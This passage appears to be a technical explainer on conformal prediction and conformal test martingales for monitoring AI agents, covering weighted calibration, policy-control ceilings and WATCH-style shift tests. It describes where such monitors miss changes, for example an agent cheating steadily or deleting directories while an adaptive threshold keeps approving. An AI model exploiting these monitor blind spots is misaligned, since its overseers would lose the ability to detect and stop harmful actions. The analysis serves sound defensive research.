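In a second experiment, the engineer designed shell proteins for a virus used in gene therapy, with separate data for training and calibration. Coverage was close to 90% at every setting. Infinite sets were rare up to λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the designed proteins had infinite sets.

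### Many rounds of feedback

An agent usually makes many choices, each based on the results of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues extended the theory to this case by returning to the formula for the probability that each value is the newest. The formula requires only a joint density for the data, meaning a rule that gives the likelihood of any sequence. The proof does not depend on exchangeability or similar conditions, though they make the weights easier to compute, so Prinster and colleagues concluded that a valid conformal method exists for any data distribution with a density.

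The weights are hard to compute because 32 old points and one new one have about 9 × 10³⁶ orderings. We also need to know the joint density, and conformal methods are popular because people rarely know it.

Feedback covariate shift makes both problems smaller. The likelihood of a sequence is then the product of each input's probability given everything before it and each outcome's probability given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same in every ordering, so they cancel, as they did in ordinary covariate shift. This leaves only the agent's probability of choosing each input, which its designers may know exactly. In the example with the test and the deployment, we didn't need to know how often deployments fail because those probabilities canceled.

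Computing the exact weights also takes fewer calculations if the first data points are independent draws from one distribution and the agent ignores the order of its past data. After 32 such points, the exact weights for the agent's fifth choice require about 52 million terms. That is feasible for a simple model, but each further choice multiplies the number of terms by about 40.

Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights using only the agent's probabilities for the last d choices. With d = 2, the fifth choice requires about 1,300 terms. In the test and deployment example, d = 1 compares only the probabilities of the second step, 50% and 10%, and gives the deployment a weight of 83% instead of 95%. The guarantee covers only exact weights, not this approximation. A larger d brings the weights closer to the exact ones but takes longer to compute. In a timing test that started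 with 16 calibration points, the calculation took 1.6 milliseconds at d = 3 and 14 seconds at d = 6.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer approximation that includes all the choices. It uses a table with a row for each round and a column for each action, where each entry is the probability that the agent's policy in that round would choose that action. The rows and columns are rescaled until each adds up to 1, because every round has one action and every action belongs to one round. The last row then gives approximate weights. In a simulated cancer diagnosis task, this method kept the rate of missed cancers lower than the d-step method did, and the d-step results moved towards the new method's results as d increased. However, the table is based only on the policies that the agent actually had, and leaves out how those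 policies would have changed if the data had come in a different order.

### Which methods kept their coverage?

Prinster and colleagues compared the d-step weights with equal weights and with the one-step weights of Fannjiang and colleagues. In the protein experiments, the agent added each new measurement to its data and updated its model before choosing the next protein. In the active learning experiments, which used data on wing noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments, the agent chose the cases its model was most uncertain about. The active learning experiments also included adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its threshold after each prediction according to whether the prediction set contained the true value. The target coverage was 90% in all experiments.

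| Experiment | Choices | Fell below 90% | Stayed at or above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, ridge regression | 5 | Equal weights, one-step | d = 2 |
| Protein design, neural network | 10 | Equal weights, one-step | d = 3 and d = 4 |
| Active learning | 70 | Equal weights, one-step, adaptive | d = 3 |

With ridge regression, the one-step weights maintained coverage for the first choice, where they are correct, but not for the second, third or fourth. The two-step weights maintained coverage for those later choices by giving wider intervals. With the neural network, the results for d = 3 and d = 4 were almost the same, so more computation would probably have added little. Some of the intervals were infinite.

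Counterintuitively, coverage tended to fall when the adaptive method was made to respond more strongly to its recent errors, and when the simpler methods started with more data. Prinster and colleagues suggest that more starting data lowers coverage because a better model proposes more extreme proteins, which increases the shift.

These results are averages over hundreds of simulations, because the guarantee is marginal. They also come from favourable conditions. The agents chose from a fixed list of options, a short formula gave the exact probability of each choice, and each option's outcome stayed the same apart from random noise.

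### Limiting the shift

A prediction set is infinite when the new point has too much weight, so one remedy is to stop the agent from making choices that would give a point that much weight. Prinster and colleagues cap the agent's preference for any option before converting preferences into probabilities. They set the cap as high as possible while keeping the new point's one-step weight below the permitted error of 10%.

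In the active learning experiments, this removed every infinite interval over all 70 choices without reducing coverage. The agent's model improved more slowly at first, but on most of the datasets its final accuracy was about the same. The ceiling rose as data accumulated, which let the agent explore more freely.

Having more past runs makes it possible to correct for larger shifts. In the example with nine past runs, the new run has a weight of exactly 10% even when all runs are weighted equally, so any shift that gives it more weight makes the 90% threshold infinite. With 18 past runs in the same proportions, a new security task has a weight of 3/33, or about 9%, and the 90% threshold is finite.

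A ceiling can also limit harm directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. In the earlier example of off-policy evaluation, the new agent would use the command line on 60% of steps instead of 20%, and the file editor on the rest, which would raise the violation rate from 8% to 14%. Suppose we cap each action's new probability at its old value. The command line then gets 0.2 and the editor keeps 0.4, which rescale to one third and two thirds and give a violation rate of 10%.

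In practice the violation rates are unknown, so the method estimates the risk from reweighted past data and adds an allowance for the worst possible result on the next action. It starts with a strict ceiling, raises it gradually, and stops before the estimate first exceeds the limit. Choosing the least restrictive policy whose estimated risk is within the limit would favour policies whose risk was underestimated by chance. For the same reason, prediction sets that are valid for a fixed policy lose their guarantee if they are used to choose the policy. The proven bound on the average risk includes an extra term that grows with how much the chosen ceiling would change if one calibration case were replaced.

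One test of *Conformal Policy Control* used a language model with only 14 million parameters, which wrote symbol sequences for an artificial molecular design task. Without a ceiling, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80%. The method kept this share under control, and with limits above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without a ceiling, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Such loose limits would be useless for preventing harmful actions. The experiments also replaced the exact weights with an estimate that treats all past policies as a single mixture, and Guo and colleagues point out that no theorem relates this estimate to the exact weights. Their own method limits the probability that a chosen policy exceeds the risk limit, not just the average risk, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

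### Does this work for a language model with tools?

The theorem holds for any distribution, but the prediction set can be too large to be useful, because a set that contains every possible outcome is also valid. For example, if each data value includes the time it was recorded, only one ordering is possible, so the newest value has all the weight and the prediction set is infinite.

The same happens within a single run of a language-model agent if the input at each step is the full record so far. The input at step nine contains the action from step eight, so the steps could not have come in any other order. If the input is only the agent's latest command, other orderings become possible, but reweighting then requires the outcome to depend on the command alone, which it usually doesn't. For example, a test suite that fails at step three may pass at step nine because the agent has since fixed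 the code. A short summary of the record could work as the input only if it included everything that affects the outcome and still left other orderings plausible.

The input has to include the action. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the input describes only the situation, a change of policy changes how the outcome depends on the input. In the example with the command line and the editor, the same task leads to a violation 8% of the time with the old agent and 14% with the new one, although neither tool has become riskier. The weights then have to depend on the outcome as well. A violation gets a weight of 14/8 = 1.75, and a clean step gets 86/92, or about 0.93. To calculate these weights, we need to know how often each action leads to a violation, which we didn't need when the outcome terms cancelled.

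Even with the action included, reweighting works only if the old agent did not rely on relevant information that the input leaves out. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments using facts missing from the patient's record. Similarly, an old agent that deploys only after its tests pass will have a good record of deployments. If the input omits the test results, reweighting will make a new agent that deploys without testing look just as reliable.

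Reweighting is more suitable when each data point is a complete run in a fresh environment and the agent influences only which task comes next. For example, an agent might choose bugs from a list with probabilities that depend on its earlier results. If every attempt starts from the same copy of the code and the agent keeps no notes, the relation between a bug and the result of trying to fix it can stay the same. Retraining the agent would change that relation, because the new version might succeed where the old one failed. The protein experiments did not have this problem, because the model changed after each measurement but the brightness of the proteins did not. The new model's errors on old proteins were therefore easy to calculate.

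The agent's probabilities are easier to obtain, at least for a company that runs its own model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a small unit of text) it produces, and the probability of a whole command is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model reasons in text before acting, the reasoning has to count as part of the action, because computing the probability of the command alone would require summing over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. A company that uses someone else's model may not have access to the token probabilities.

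The log of a run also lacks some of the probabilities that the weights require. It records the probability of each action after the events that came before it, but the weights also require its probability after the same events in other orders. Computing these means rerunning the model on rearranged notes if the agent keeps notes, or retraining it on rearranged data if the agent learns by retraining. Such retraining is practical for ridge regression but not for a large language model.

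Long actions also produce extreme weights. Taufiq notes that the ratio between two policies' probabilities becomes extreme when the policies differ greatly, especially when there are many possible actions. If an updated model makes each token of a 100-token command 1.1 times as likely as before, the command's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. Grouping commands by type, such as reading a file or sending an email, keeps the weights moderate, but the relation between each type and the outcome must then stay fixed.

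The agent's probabilities account only for the part of the shift that the agent causes. Conformal policy control assumes that the distribution of situations the agent meets stays the same. If users submit harder tasks because they have seen the agent succeed, the density ratio also depends on how users choose tasks, for which there is no known formula.

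## Can conformal p-values be turned into a running test of change?

A monitor can turn conformal p-values into a running test by betting against them, provided the p-values are independent when nothing has changed. Exchangeable data guarantee this independence. Weighted p-values, which allow for an expected shift, need a further condition that the steps of an AI agent usually violate.

### Betting on ranks

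The p-values described so far compare one new case with a calibration set. For a running test, the monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far. A rank can take only a few values, so the monitor picks the p-value at random from the range that the rank allows. For example, if one of nine earlier scores is larger than the tenth, the p-value is a random number between 0.1 and 0.2. When the data are exchangeable, each p-value is then uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

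The p-values are also independent. With three scores, for example, the second score can rank first or second among the first two, and the third can take any of three ranks among all three. Each of the six possible orders of the scores produces a different one of the six combinations of ranks. If all the orders are equally likely, so are all the combinations, which means the two ranks are independent. The same counting works for any number of scores.

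Vladimir Vovk and colleagues used this fact in 2003 to build conformal test martingales. Each p-value p multiplies a gambler's wealth by f(p), where f is any nonnegative function with an average of 1 between 0 and 1. One choice is f(p) = 1/(2√p), which is 5 at p = 0.01, 1 at p = 0.25 and 0.5 at p = 1. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 25. Because the p-values are independent and uniform, no choice of bets can make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most 5%.

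The null hypothesis is that the data are exchangeable, not that the agent is behaving acceptably. If an agent cheats on 30% of its runs throughout monitoring, the test has no change to detect. A harmless change, such as a new kind of task, can set off the alarm. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, conformal test martingales did not grow when a harmful shift was already present at the start. When the shift came after a short normal period, only a small fraction of the tests detected a change that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

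One reason for such misses is that scores from after the change join the collection, so later scores soon look normal by comparison. Another is that a test can detect a change only through its score. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) points out that exchangeable data always give uniform p-values, but uniform p-values do not prove that the data are exchangeable. Some changes therefore leave the p-values uniform, and the test cannot detect them.

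### Why a healthy agent's steps set off the alarm

Suppose a well-behaved coding agent reads files, then edits them, then runs commands, and its suspicion score rises a little at every step. Each score is the highest so far, so the p-value at step t lies between 0 and 1/t. If the p-value is always at the midpoint of that range, the bet 1/(2√p) raises the wealth to 12.5 at step eight and 27 at step nine. The monitor raises an alarm although the agent has done nothing wrong.

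Scores without a trend can do the same if neighbouring scores are similar. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that watch the errors of forecasting models. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so the outcomes used to score two successive forecasts had 95 values in common. High scores therefore came in long clusters. In a simulation where the scoring rule was exactly right, the wealth reached the 5% alarm level in 58 or 59 of 60 runs when the outcomes overlapped, and in 2 or 3 when they did not.

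On five real data streams, the wealth reached the alarm level in all 180 runs. This did not require learning, because the combined errors of models that never updated also set off the alarm in all 45 runs.

These experiments did not involve agents, but a monitor that scores the full record after every step probably has the same problem, since the record at step 50 contains the whole record from step 49. Han and colleagues found that using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in the simulation with the correct scoring rule. On the real data, it cut the share of tests that raised an alarm from around 65% to around 4%, but this result is not backed by a proof. Spacing out the scores is less promising for an agent, because its record at step 100 still contains step 1.

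Whole runs are a better unit, since they can be exchangeable when an agent starts each one afresh. A martingale built on one number per run, such as the run's highest suspicion score, tests whether the agent's runs have changed, for example after an unannounced model update. Because the test accumulates evidence over many runs, it cannot stop a single bad run in time.

Comparing each step with the same step of past runs gives a valid p-value at each step. But the p-values within a run are not independent, because a run on a difficult task may rank high at many steps, so the gambler cannot multiply the winnings. The monitor can still divide the permitted error among the steps. With a limit of 5% over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%, and without random tie-breaking a p-value that small requires at least 1,999 past runs.

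### What the gambler may know

A conformal test martingale works only because the gambler knows less than the monitor does. In the earlier example of flags with an unknown but constant chance, no bet on the next flag could make money. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for sequences of zeros and ones. If the gambler sees the raw data and the bets must be fair or unfavourable under every exchangeable distribution, the wealth can never rise, whatever the data. This is because each bet must be fair or unfavourable for every possible chance of a one, and any sequence can be produced by letting that chance vary from step to step.

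Ramdas and colleagues give two ways around this problem in their survey. One is universal inference, described earlier, and the other is to discard some of the information. A conformal test martingale does the latter by showing the gambler only the p-values, not the scores. The distribution of the next score is unknown, but the next p-value is uniformly distributed if nothing has changed, so the gambler can bet on it at known odds.

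Those odds are fair only if the gambler can't see the scores. Suppose scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the first two are 0.1 and 0.2. The third then has an 80% chance of being the largest, compared with a one-in-three chance before any scores are seen. A bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the third score is the largest has an expected payout of 2.4 for a gambler who has seen the first two. The gambler's wealth is a martingale with respect to the filtration of p-values, but not that of the raw data.

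The people who run a monitor see the raw data and may stop the test because of what they see. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, work out which guarantees still hold when they do. For example, suppose the scores are evenly spread as before, and a gambler bets that the second score will be higher than the first. The gambler's wealth doubles if the bet wins and falls to zero if it loses. An operator looks at the first score, stops the test if it is above 0.5, and otherwise lets the bet go ahead.

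Half of the time, the operator stops with a wealth of 1. In the other half, the first score is low, so the bet wins 75% of the time and the average wealth is 1.5. The overall average is 1.25, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value. But the chance of ending with a wealth of 2 is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%, below the 50% limit from Ville's inequality.

The limit on alarms survives because the operator's choices do not affect whether the wealth would eventually reach the threshold, and stopping early can only hide a crossing. The average wealth at stopping is not protected in this way, since the operator can stop when the prospects are poor and continue when they are good. Choe and Ramdas show the same effect with independent coin flips that land on one 30% of the time. When they stopped at the first five zeros in a row, the conformal test's wealth averaged 1.39 over 10,000 runs. A universal inference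 e-process, which is valid relative to the raw data, averaged 0.25.

A team that reads its agent's trajectories can therefore keep using an alarm at a wealth of 20, and can switch the monitor off at any time. But if the team stops at 7 because of what it read, that 7 is not an e-value, so the team can't use it as the starting wealth of another test or average it with an e-process that is valid for the raw data.

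Choe and Ramdas prove that the functions that correct for quoting the peak wealth in hindsight also correct for this. Compared with the square-root rule described earlier, a function that turns a peak of M into (M − 1 − ln M)/(ln M)² is harsher on moderate evidence and kinder to strong evidence:

| Peak wealth | Square root minus 1 | (M − 1 − ln M)/(ln M)² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9 | 4.5 |
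| 10,000 | 99 | 118 |

After this discount, the conformal test can be averaged with the universal inference e-process, which is useful because the two detect different patterns. In Choe and Ramdas's setting, the universal inference e-process detects streaks but has no power against a change in level, and the reverse is true of the conformal test.

If the raw data are used to choose the bets, even the 5% limit on alarms no longer has a proof, and no discount fixes this. This happens, for example, when a language model reads the trajectories before deciding how much to bet on the next p-value.

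### A test that allows for an expected shift

An ordinary conformal test martingale will eventually raise an alarm even if only the users' tasks change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests a narrower claim by replacing the martingale's p-values with weighted ones. These are computed as in weighted conformal prediction, except that the new score and any scores equal to it count with only a random fraction of their weight.

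The null hypothesis is that the relation between input and outcome has not changed and that the inputs have shifted exactly as an estimated density ratio describes. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false, so it can also result from a poor estimate of that ratio.

WATCH runs two tests side by side. The main test begins with equal weights, like an ordinary conformal test. The second looks only at the inputs and scores each one by its distance from its nearest neighbours. When the input test's wealth passes a set threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. It converts the classifier's output into density ratios and uses them as weights in the main test.

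The two results together suggest a cause. If only the input test has grown, the inputs have shifted in a way that reweighting can handle. If both tests have grown, the shift in inputs is probably too extreme for reweighting. If only the main test has grown, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This diagnosis can be wrong when the inputs and the relation both change, because that would look like an extreme shift in the inputs.

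Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a survey of medical spending, with a shift in the inputs after the 500th of 3,000 new cases. The shift was harmless in that the prediction sets still contained at least the target 90% of outcomes. On average over 200 repetitions, the ordinary conformal test raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted test adapted to the shift and did not. In an experiment with photographs, the weighted test raised an alarm only for the most severe change in brightness, not for mild or moderate ones.

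Another experiment changed the relationship between input and outcome and counted the observations between the change and the alarm, with false alarms limited to 1%. The comparison method was Podkopaev and Ramdas's loss tracking, which here followed how often the prediction sets missed the true outcome.

| Data | Weighted test | Ordinary conformal test | Loss tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
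| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

The conformal tests detected changes three to five times as fast as loss tracking. The weights reduce unnecessary alarms but contributed almost nothing to this speed. Part of the speed probably comes from using the full rank of each error, while loss tracking records only a hit or a miss. The gap also depends on the kind of guarantee. When the methods only had to average 20,000 observations before a false alarm, the delays on the medical data were closer, at 102.1 for the weighted test and 111.3 for the faster version of loss tracking.

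None of these experiments involved agents, and a change that the method counts as "harmless" could still matter when monitoring an agent. Suppose an agent moves from writing documentation to deploying software, and deployments fail at the same rate as before. The total number of failures goes up, but the predictions about each task are still right, so the main test may not raise an alarm and only the input test would detect the change.

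### The condition missing from the theorem

The guarantee for WATCH depends on a theorem that weighted p-values are independent and uniform. The first four versions of the paper wrongly stated that the theorem holds for any distribution of the data, as long as the weights are exactly right. Prinster and colleagues corrected it in the fifth version, after a review of the theory using Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, exposed the error. The model also helped draft a counterexample and the missing condition.

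The condition, called bag sufficiency, requires each new observation to depend only on which values came before, not on their order. The name comes from picturing the past values in a bag, where their order is lost.

The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. Let 1 be a flagged step and 0 a clean one, and use the value itself as the score. The first two observations are fair coin flips. If they are the same, the third is another fair coin flip. If they differ, the third repeats the second. The third observation therefore depends on the order of the first two, because 0 then 1 is followed by 1, while 1 then 0 is followed by 0.

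To find the weights for the third p-value, suppose the bag contains two 0s and a 1. The sequence 001 has probability 1/8, 100 has probability 1/4, and 010 can't occur, so the 1 came last with probability 1/3. If the 1 came last, no score is larger, and the p-value is a random number between 0 and 1/3. If a 0 came last, the p-value lies between 1/3 and 1. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

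| Sequence | Probability | Second p-value | Third p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 011 | 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Each p-value is exactly uniform when we average over the six sequences. For example, the chance that the third p-value is below 1/3 is 1/24 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 0 + 0 + 1/24, which equals 1/3.

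Now suppose the gambler sees that the second p-value is below 1/2. This rules out 100 and raises the probability of 011 from 1/4 to 1/2, while the other four sequences stay at 1/8. The average of the third p-value is then 5/12 instead of 1/2. The gambler places a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which would be fair if p were still uniform. The average multiplier is 1.5 − 5/12 = 13/12, an expected gain of 8.3%.

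The null hypothesis of the original theorem is true throughout this example and the weights are exact, yet the gambler still expects a profit. The wealth is therefore not a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality does not apply. If the second p-value is above 1/2, the opposite bet, 0.5 + p, also gains 8.3%. If this pattern recurred in fresh groups of three, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 70 groups, and a false alarm would be certain in the long run.

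The gambler doesn't need to know the pattern. Betting 1.5 − p on both the second and the third p-value gives an average final wealth of 1.02, because small p-values tend to occur together.

Hiding the raw data does not help here, because the p-values carry information about the order of the observations. A low second p-value makes it more likely that the sequence began with 0 then 1, and the third observation depends on that order. The proof of the theorem works backwards, removing the newest value from the bag and then assuming that this value gives no information about the order of the rest. Bag sufficiency justifies that assumption.

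The error affects only the combination of p-values over time. Each weighted p-value is still valid by itself, so the coverage of a single weighted prediction set does not depend on bag sufficiency. WATCH also tests a hypothesis that satisfies the condition, because it assumes the observations are independent. Prinster and colleagues therefore conclude that the correction does not affect their experimental claims.

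### Agents that depend on order

The paper does not test AI agents, so applying bag sufficiency to them is a matter of inference. A language model reads its context as a sequence, and order changes what it does next. An agent that edits a file and then sees the tests pass may finish the task, but one that edits the file after the tests pass has reason to run them again. The bag contains the same two events in both cases, but the next action is different. The steps of a single run will therefore usually violate bag sufficiency, even if the monitor knows the exact probability of every action.

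The same problem can arise between runs. An agent that keeps a log of its work may give more weight to the latest entries, and a model fine-tuned on successive runs may depend on the order of training. By contrast, a system that fits ridge regression to all its past data before each choice, as the simulated protein designers did, treats those data symmetrically. Bag sufficiency then holds if the outcomes also do not depend on the order of earlier choices.

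Putting the full record into every observation would satisfy the condition, but the test would have no power. As with weighted prediction sets, the newest record would have all the weight, so its p-value would just be the random number that breaks ties.

Shuffling an agent's notes before each run may be more practical. The next run would then depend on what the notes contain but not on the order in which the agent wrote them. But shuffling changes the agent and may make it perform worse, since the latest note is often the one that is still true.

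The counterexample does not show how many false alarms a real agent would cause. That depends on how strongly order affects the agent's behaviour and on whether the gambler's bets exploit the resulting pattern in the p-values. Learned bets may be more prone to false alarms than simple ones because they are designed to find patterns in past p-values.

### Reusing one calibration set

WATCH has another gap, which Prinster and colleagues describe in an appendix. Once the main test begins to adapt, WATCH freezes the calibration set and compares every later case with it. This saves computation and keeps cases from after a change out of that set. But the later p-values all depend on the same calibration scores, so they are not independent. The corrected theorem covers only the first p-value computed this way.

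To see the dependence, suppose nine calibration scores leave ten gaps where a new score can fall, counting the spaces below the lowest and above the highest. The first new score has a 1/10 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, this suggests that the calibration scores happened to be low, so the second score has a 2/11 chance of landing there too. If both land there, the chance for the third is 3/12.

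Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, prove the general rule. With n calibration scores, the chance that new score number t falls in a given gap is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t).

This is the same rule as for an urn from which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The rule holds for every distribution as long as nothing has changed.

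A gambler who treats the gaps as equally likely at every step can profit from this even when the data haven't changed. A larger calibration set slows this but doesn't stop it. With 1,000 calibration scores, the average p-value of new cases typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.009. A gambler who learned the direction and bet the best amount on it would gain about 0.05% per case, enough to reach a wealth of 20 after roughly 6,000 cases, which a monitor that scores thousands of runs a day would reach within days.

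There are several ways to repair the test, each with a cost:

- A fresh calibration set for every new case makes the p-values independent again, but it uses up an enormous amount of data.
- Prinster and colleagues offer the alternative of adding to the null hypothesis the claim that the calibration scores match the true distribution exactly. An alarm may then mean only that the calibration set was too small.
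- Kuang and Xia keep the frozen set and have the gambler bet at the urn's odds. The wealth is then a true test martingale, and the false alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, stays within α.
- Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a method by Shaer and colleagues that charges the gambler a fee on every bet, large enough to cover the likely error in the calibration set.

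That fee comes from a confidence band around the calibration scores, which has a probability δ of being wrong. With 1,000 scores and δ = 5%, the simplest band has a width of 0.043, so the gambler makes money only if the average p-value differs from 1/2 by more than that. The total chance of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 9.75% if α is also 5%. Setting both α and δ to about 2.5% keeps the total within 5%.

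In Kuang and Xia's simulations, betting at the urn's odds reached 80% power sooner than Shaer and colleagues' method with the fee. But Kuang and Xia also prove that a calibration set of fixed size limits the power of any method that works for every distribution, however long the method runs. A finite set of past scores leaves some doubt about the distribution of normal scores, and new scores cannot remove that doubt if they may come from a changed system.

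A careless experiment can miss the problem of reusing a reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each score from a safety classifier with 500 frozen scores from harmless prompts. The paper acknowledges that it has no proof of the required property when the reference set is reused, and calls its false alarm limits nominal. Its stored test of false alarms drew the supposedly new scores from the same 500, so the reference set matched the test data perfectly and the test could not reveal false alarms caused by an unrepresentative reference set.

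## What can be promised when the shift is unknown?

When nobody knows how the data will change, three weaker guarantees are still possible, though none of them rules out a single serious error. A method can bound how much coverage could be lost under a shift of a given size, keep the average error rate on target over a long period, or release only outputs that have passed a running test.

### Fixed weights and a stated loss

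Weighted conformal prediction, as described so far, needs a known density ratio. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) instead choose the weights before seeing the data and give more weight to the past cases they trust most. If the data may drift, a case from k steps ago can get a weight of ρ^k, with ρ slightly below 1. The new case gets a weight of 1, and the weighted scores set the threshold as before.

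How much the guarantee weakens depends on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a classifier flags 10% of good runs in one month and 13% in the next, the distance between the two months' distributions of flags for good runs is 0.03.

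Let Z be the whole sequence of past cases followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage falls short of its target by at most

sum over past cases i of (weight of i / total weight) × (distance between Z and Zⁱ).

This guarantee holds for any data. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the joint distribution, so the fixed weights do not reduce coverage. If the cases are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

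Suppose a monitor uses each good run's highest suspicion score, runs are independent, and the distribution of these scores moves by at most 0.0001 per run. With ρ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so a 5% limit on false alarms becomes 7%. With equal weights on the last 1,000 runs, the limit becomes 15%. The loss is added to the error rate, so it matters most for strict limits, and a loss of 0.02 would raise a 1% limit to 3%.

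Sudden changes are harder to handle. If the last one came k runs ago, the loss is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 runs and takes about 300 runs to fall below 5 points. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old runs faster, but at 0.95 or below the new run has more than 5% of the total weight, so a monitor with a 5% limit could never raise an alarm.

In a simulation with two sudden changes and a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of outcomes and the version with ρ = 0.99 covered 88.4%. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, they covered 85.2% and 89.0%. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity data, which made them exchangeable, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage rose to 89.9%.

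A team monitoring an agent usually cannot compute the bound, because it depends on the distribution of a run that has not happened yet. Estimating that distribution would take many labelled runs of the new kind, and a team that had them could calibrate on them directly. If the agent keeps notes, its runs also depend on each other, and swapping an early run with a later one that quotes it gives a sequence that could never occur, so the distance is 1, its maximum. Comparing only the scores also gives a valid bound, which can be much smaller, but the distribution of future scores is unknown too. Barber and colleagues suggest that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights. They leave open whether one can tell from the data when the loss is large.

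### Correcting the threshold after every error

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) assumes nothing about the shift. A tool could use its method to predict, before an agent runs a command, an upper limit on how many files the command will change. The target error rate is 5%, and the tool checks each prediction after the command has run.

Instead of always using the target α, the tool uses a working error level αₜ, which it updates after each step:

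αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. With α = 5%, an error lowers the working level by 0.00475 and makes the next prediction more cautious. A correct prediction raises it by 0.00025, so 19 correct predictions cancel one error.

If the working level falls below 0, the prediction set contains every outcome and an error is impossible. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and an error is certain. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Every error beyond the permitted share pushes the level down by γ, so the excess cannot keep growing. After T steps,

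|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. If the working level starts at 5%, the right-hand side is 191/T. The bound therefore allows a gap of up to 19 percentage points after 1,000 steps, and it falls to one point after 19,100 steps.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices with a target coverage of 90%. They chose four stocks because a fixed level clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage on these stocks, measured over two-year windows, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. With the fixed level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis.

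### What a long-run average leaves out

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a guarantee on long-run average coverage does not exclude uninformative predictions or ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. For example, a tool could predict "any number of files" for 19 commands out of every 20 and "fewer than zero" for the twentieth. Its predictions would be wrong exactly 5% of the time on any sequence but would tell the user nothing.

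The update rule of Gibbs and Candès can also allow a long run of errors when errors do the most harm. Suppose an agent changes no files for 3,800 commands, so every prediction is right. The working level climbs from 5% to 100%, and the predicted number of files shrinks. If the agent then begins to delete directories, the tool can be wrong 211 times in a row before the working level drops below zero. The average error over all 4,011 commands is 5.3%, close to the target, but a company that automatically approved commands with low predictions could have approved all 211 deletions.

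An average is a reasonable goal when errors are small and later successes make up for them. If one error deletes the only copy of a customer database, 19 correct predictions afterwards do not restore it. Limiting the risk of each action to 0.005% keeps the chance of any such error in 1,000 actions below 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed system meets that limit takes about 60,000 independent test actions without an error, preferably in a copy of the real environment.

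The method also needs the outcome at every step, but a blocked command has none. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses partial feedback with a method intended to keep prediction sets small as well as achieve long-run coverage.

Other work gives stronger guarantees. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift to be known. Liang and colleagues measure how far the probability of coverage, given past data, is from the target at each step, and add up these gaps. The tool that alternates between "any number" and "fewer than zero" does badly on this measure because its coverage is always 100% or 0%. The method from Liang and colleagues checks for drift and updates its calibration set in response. However, their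 proofs assume that the data points are independent, which is false when an agent reacts to its own results.

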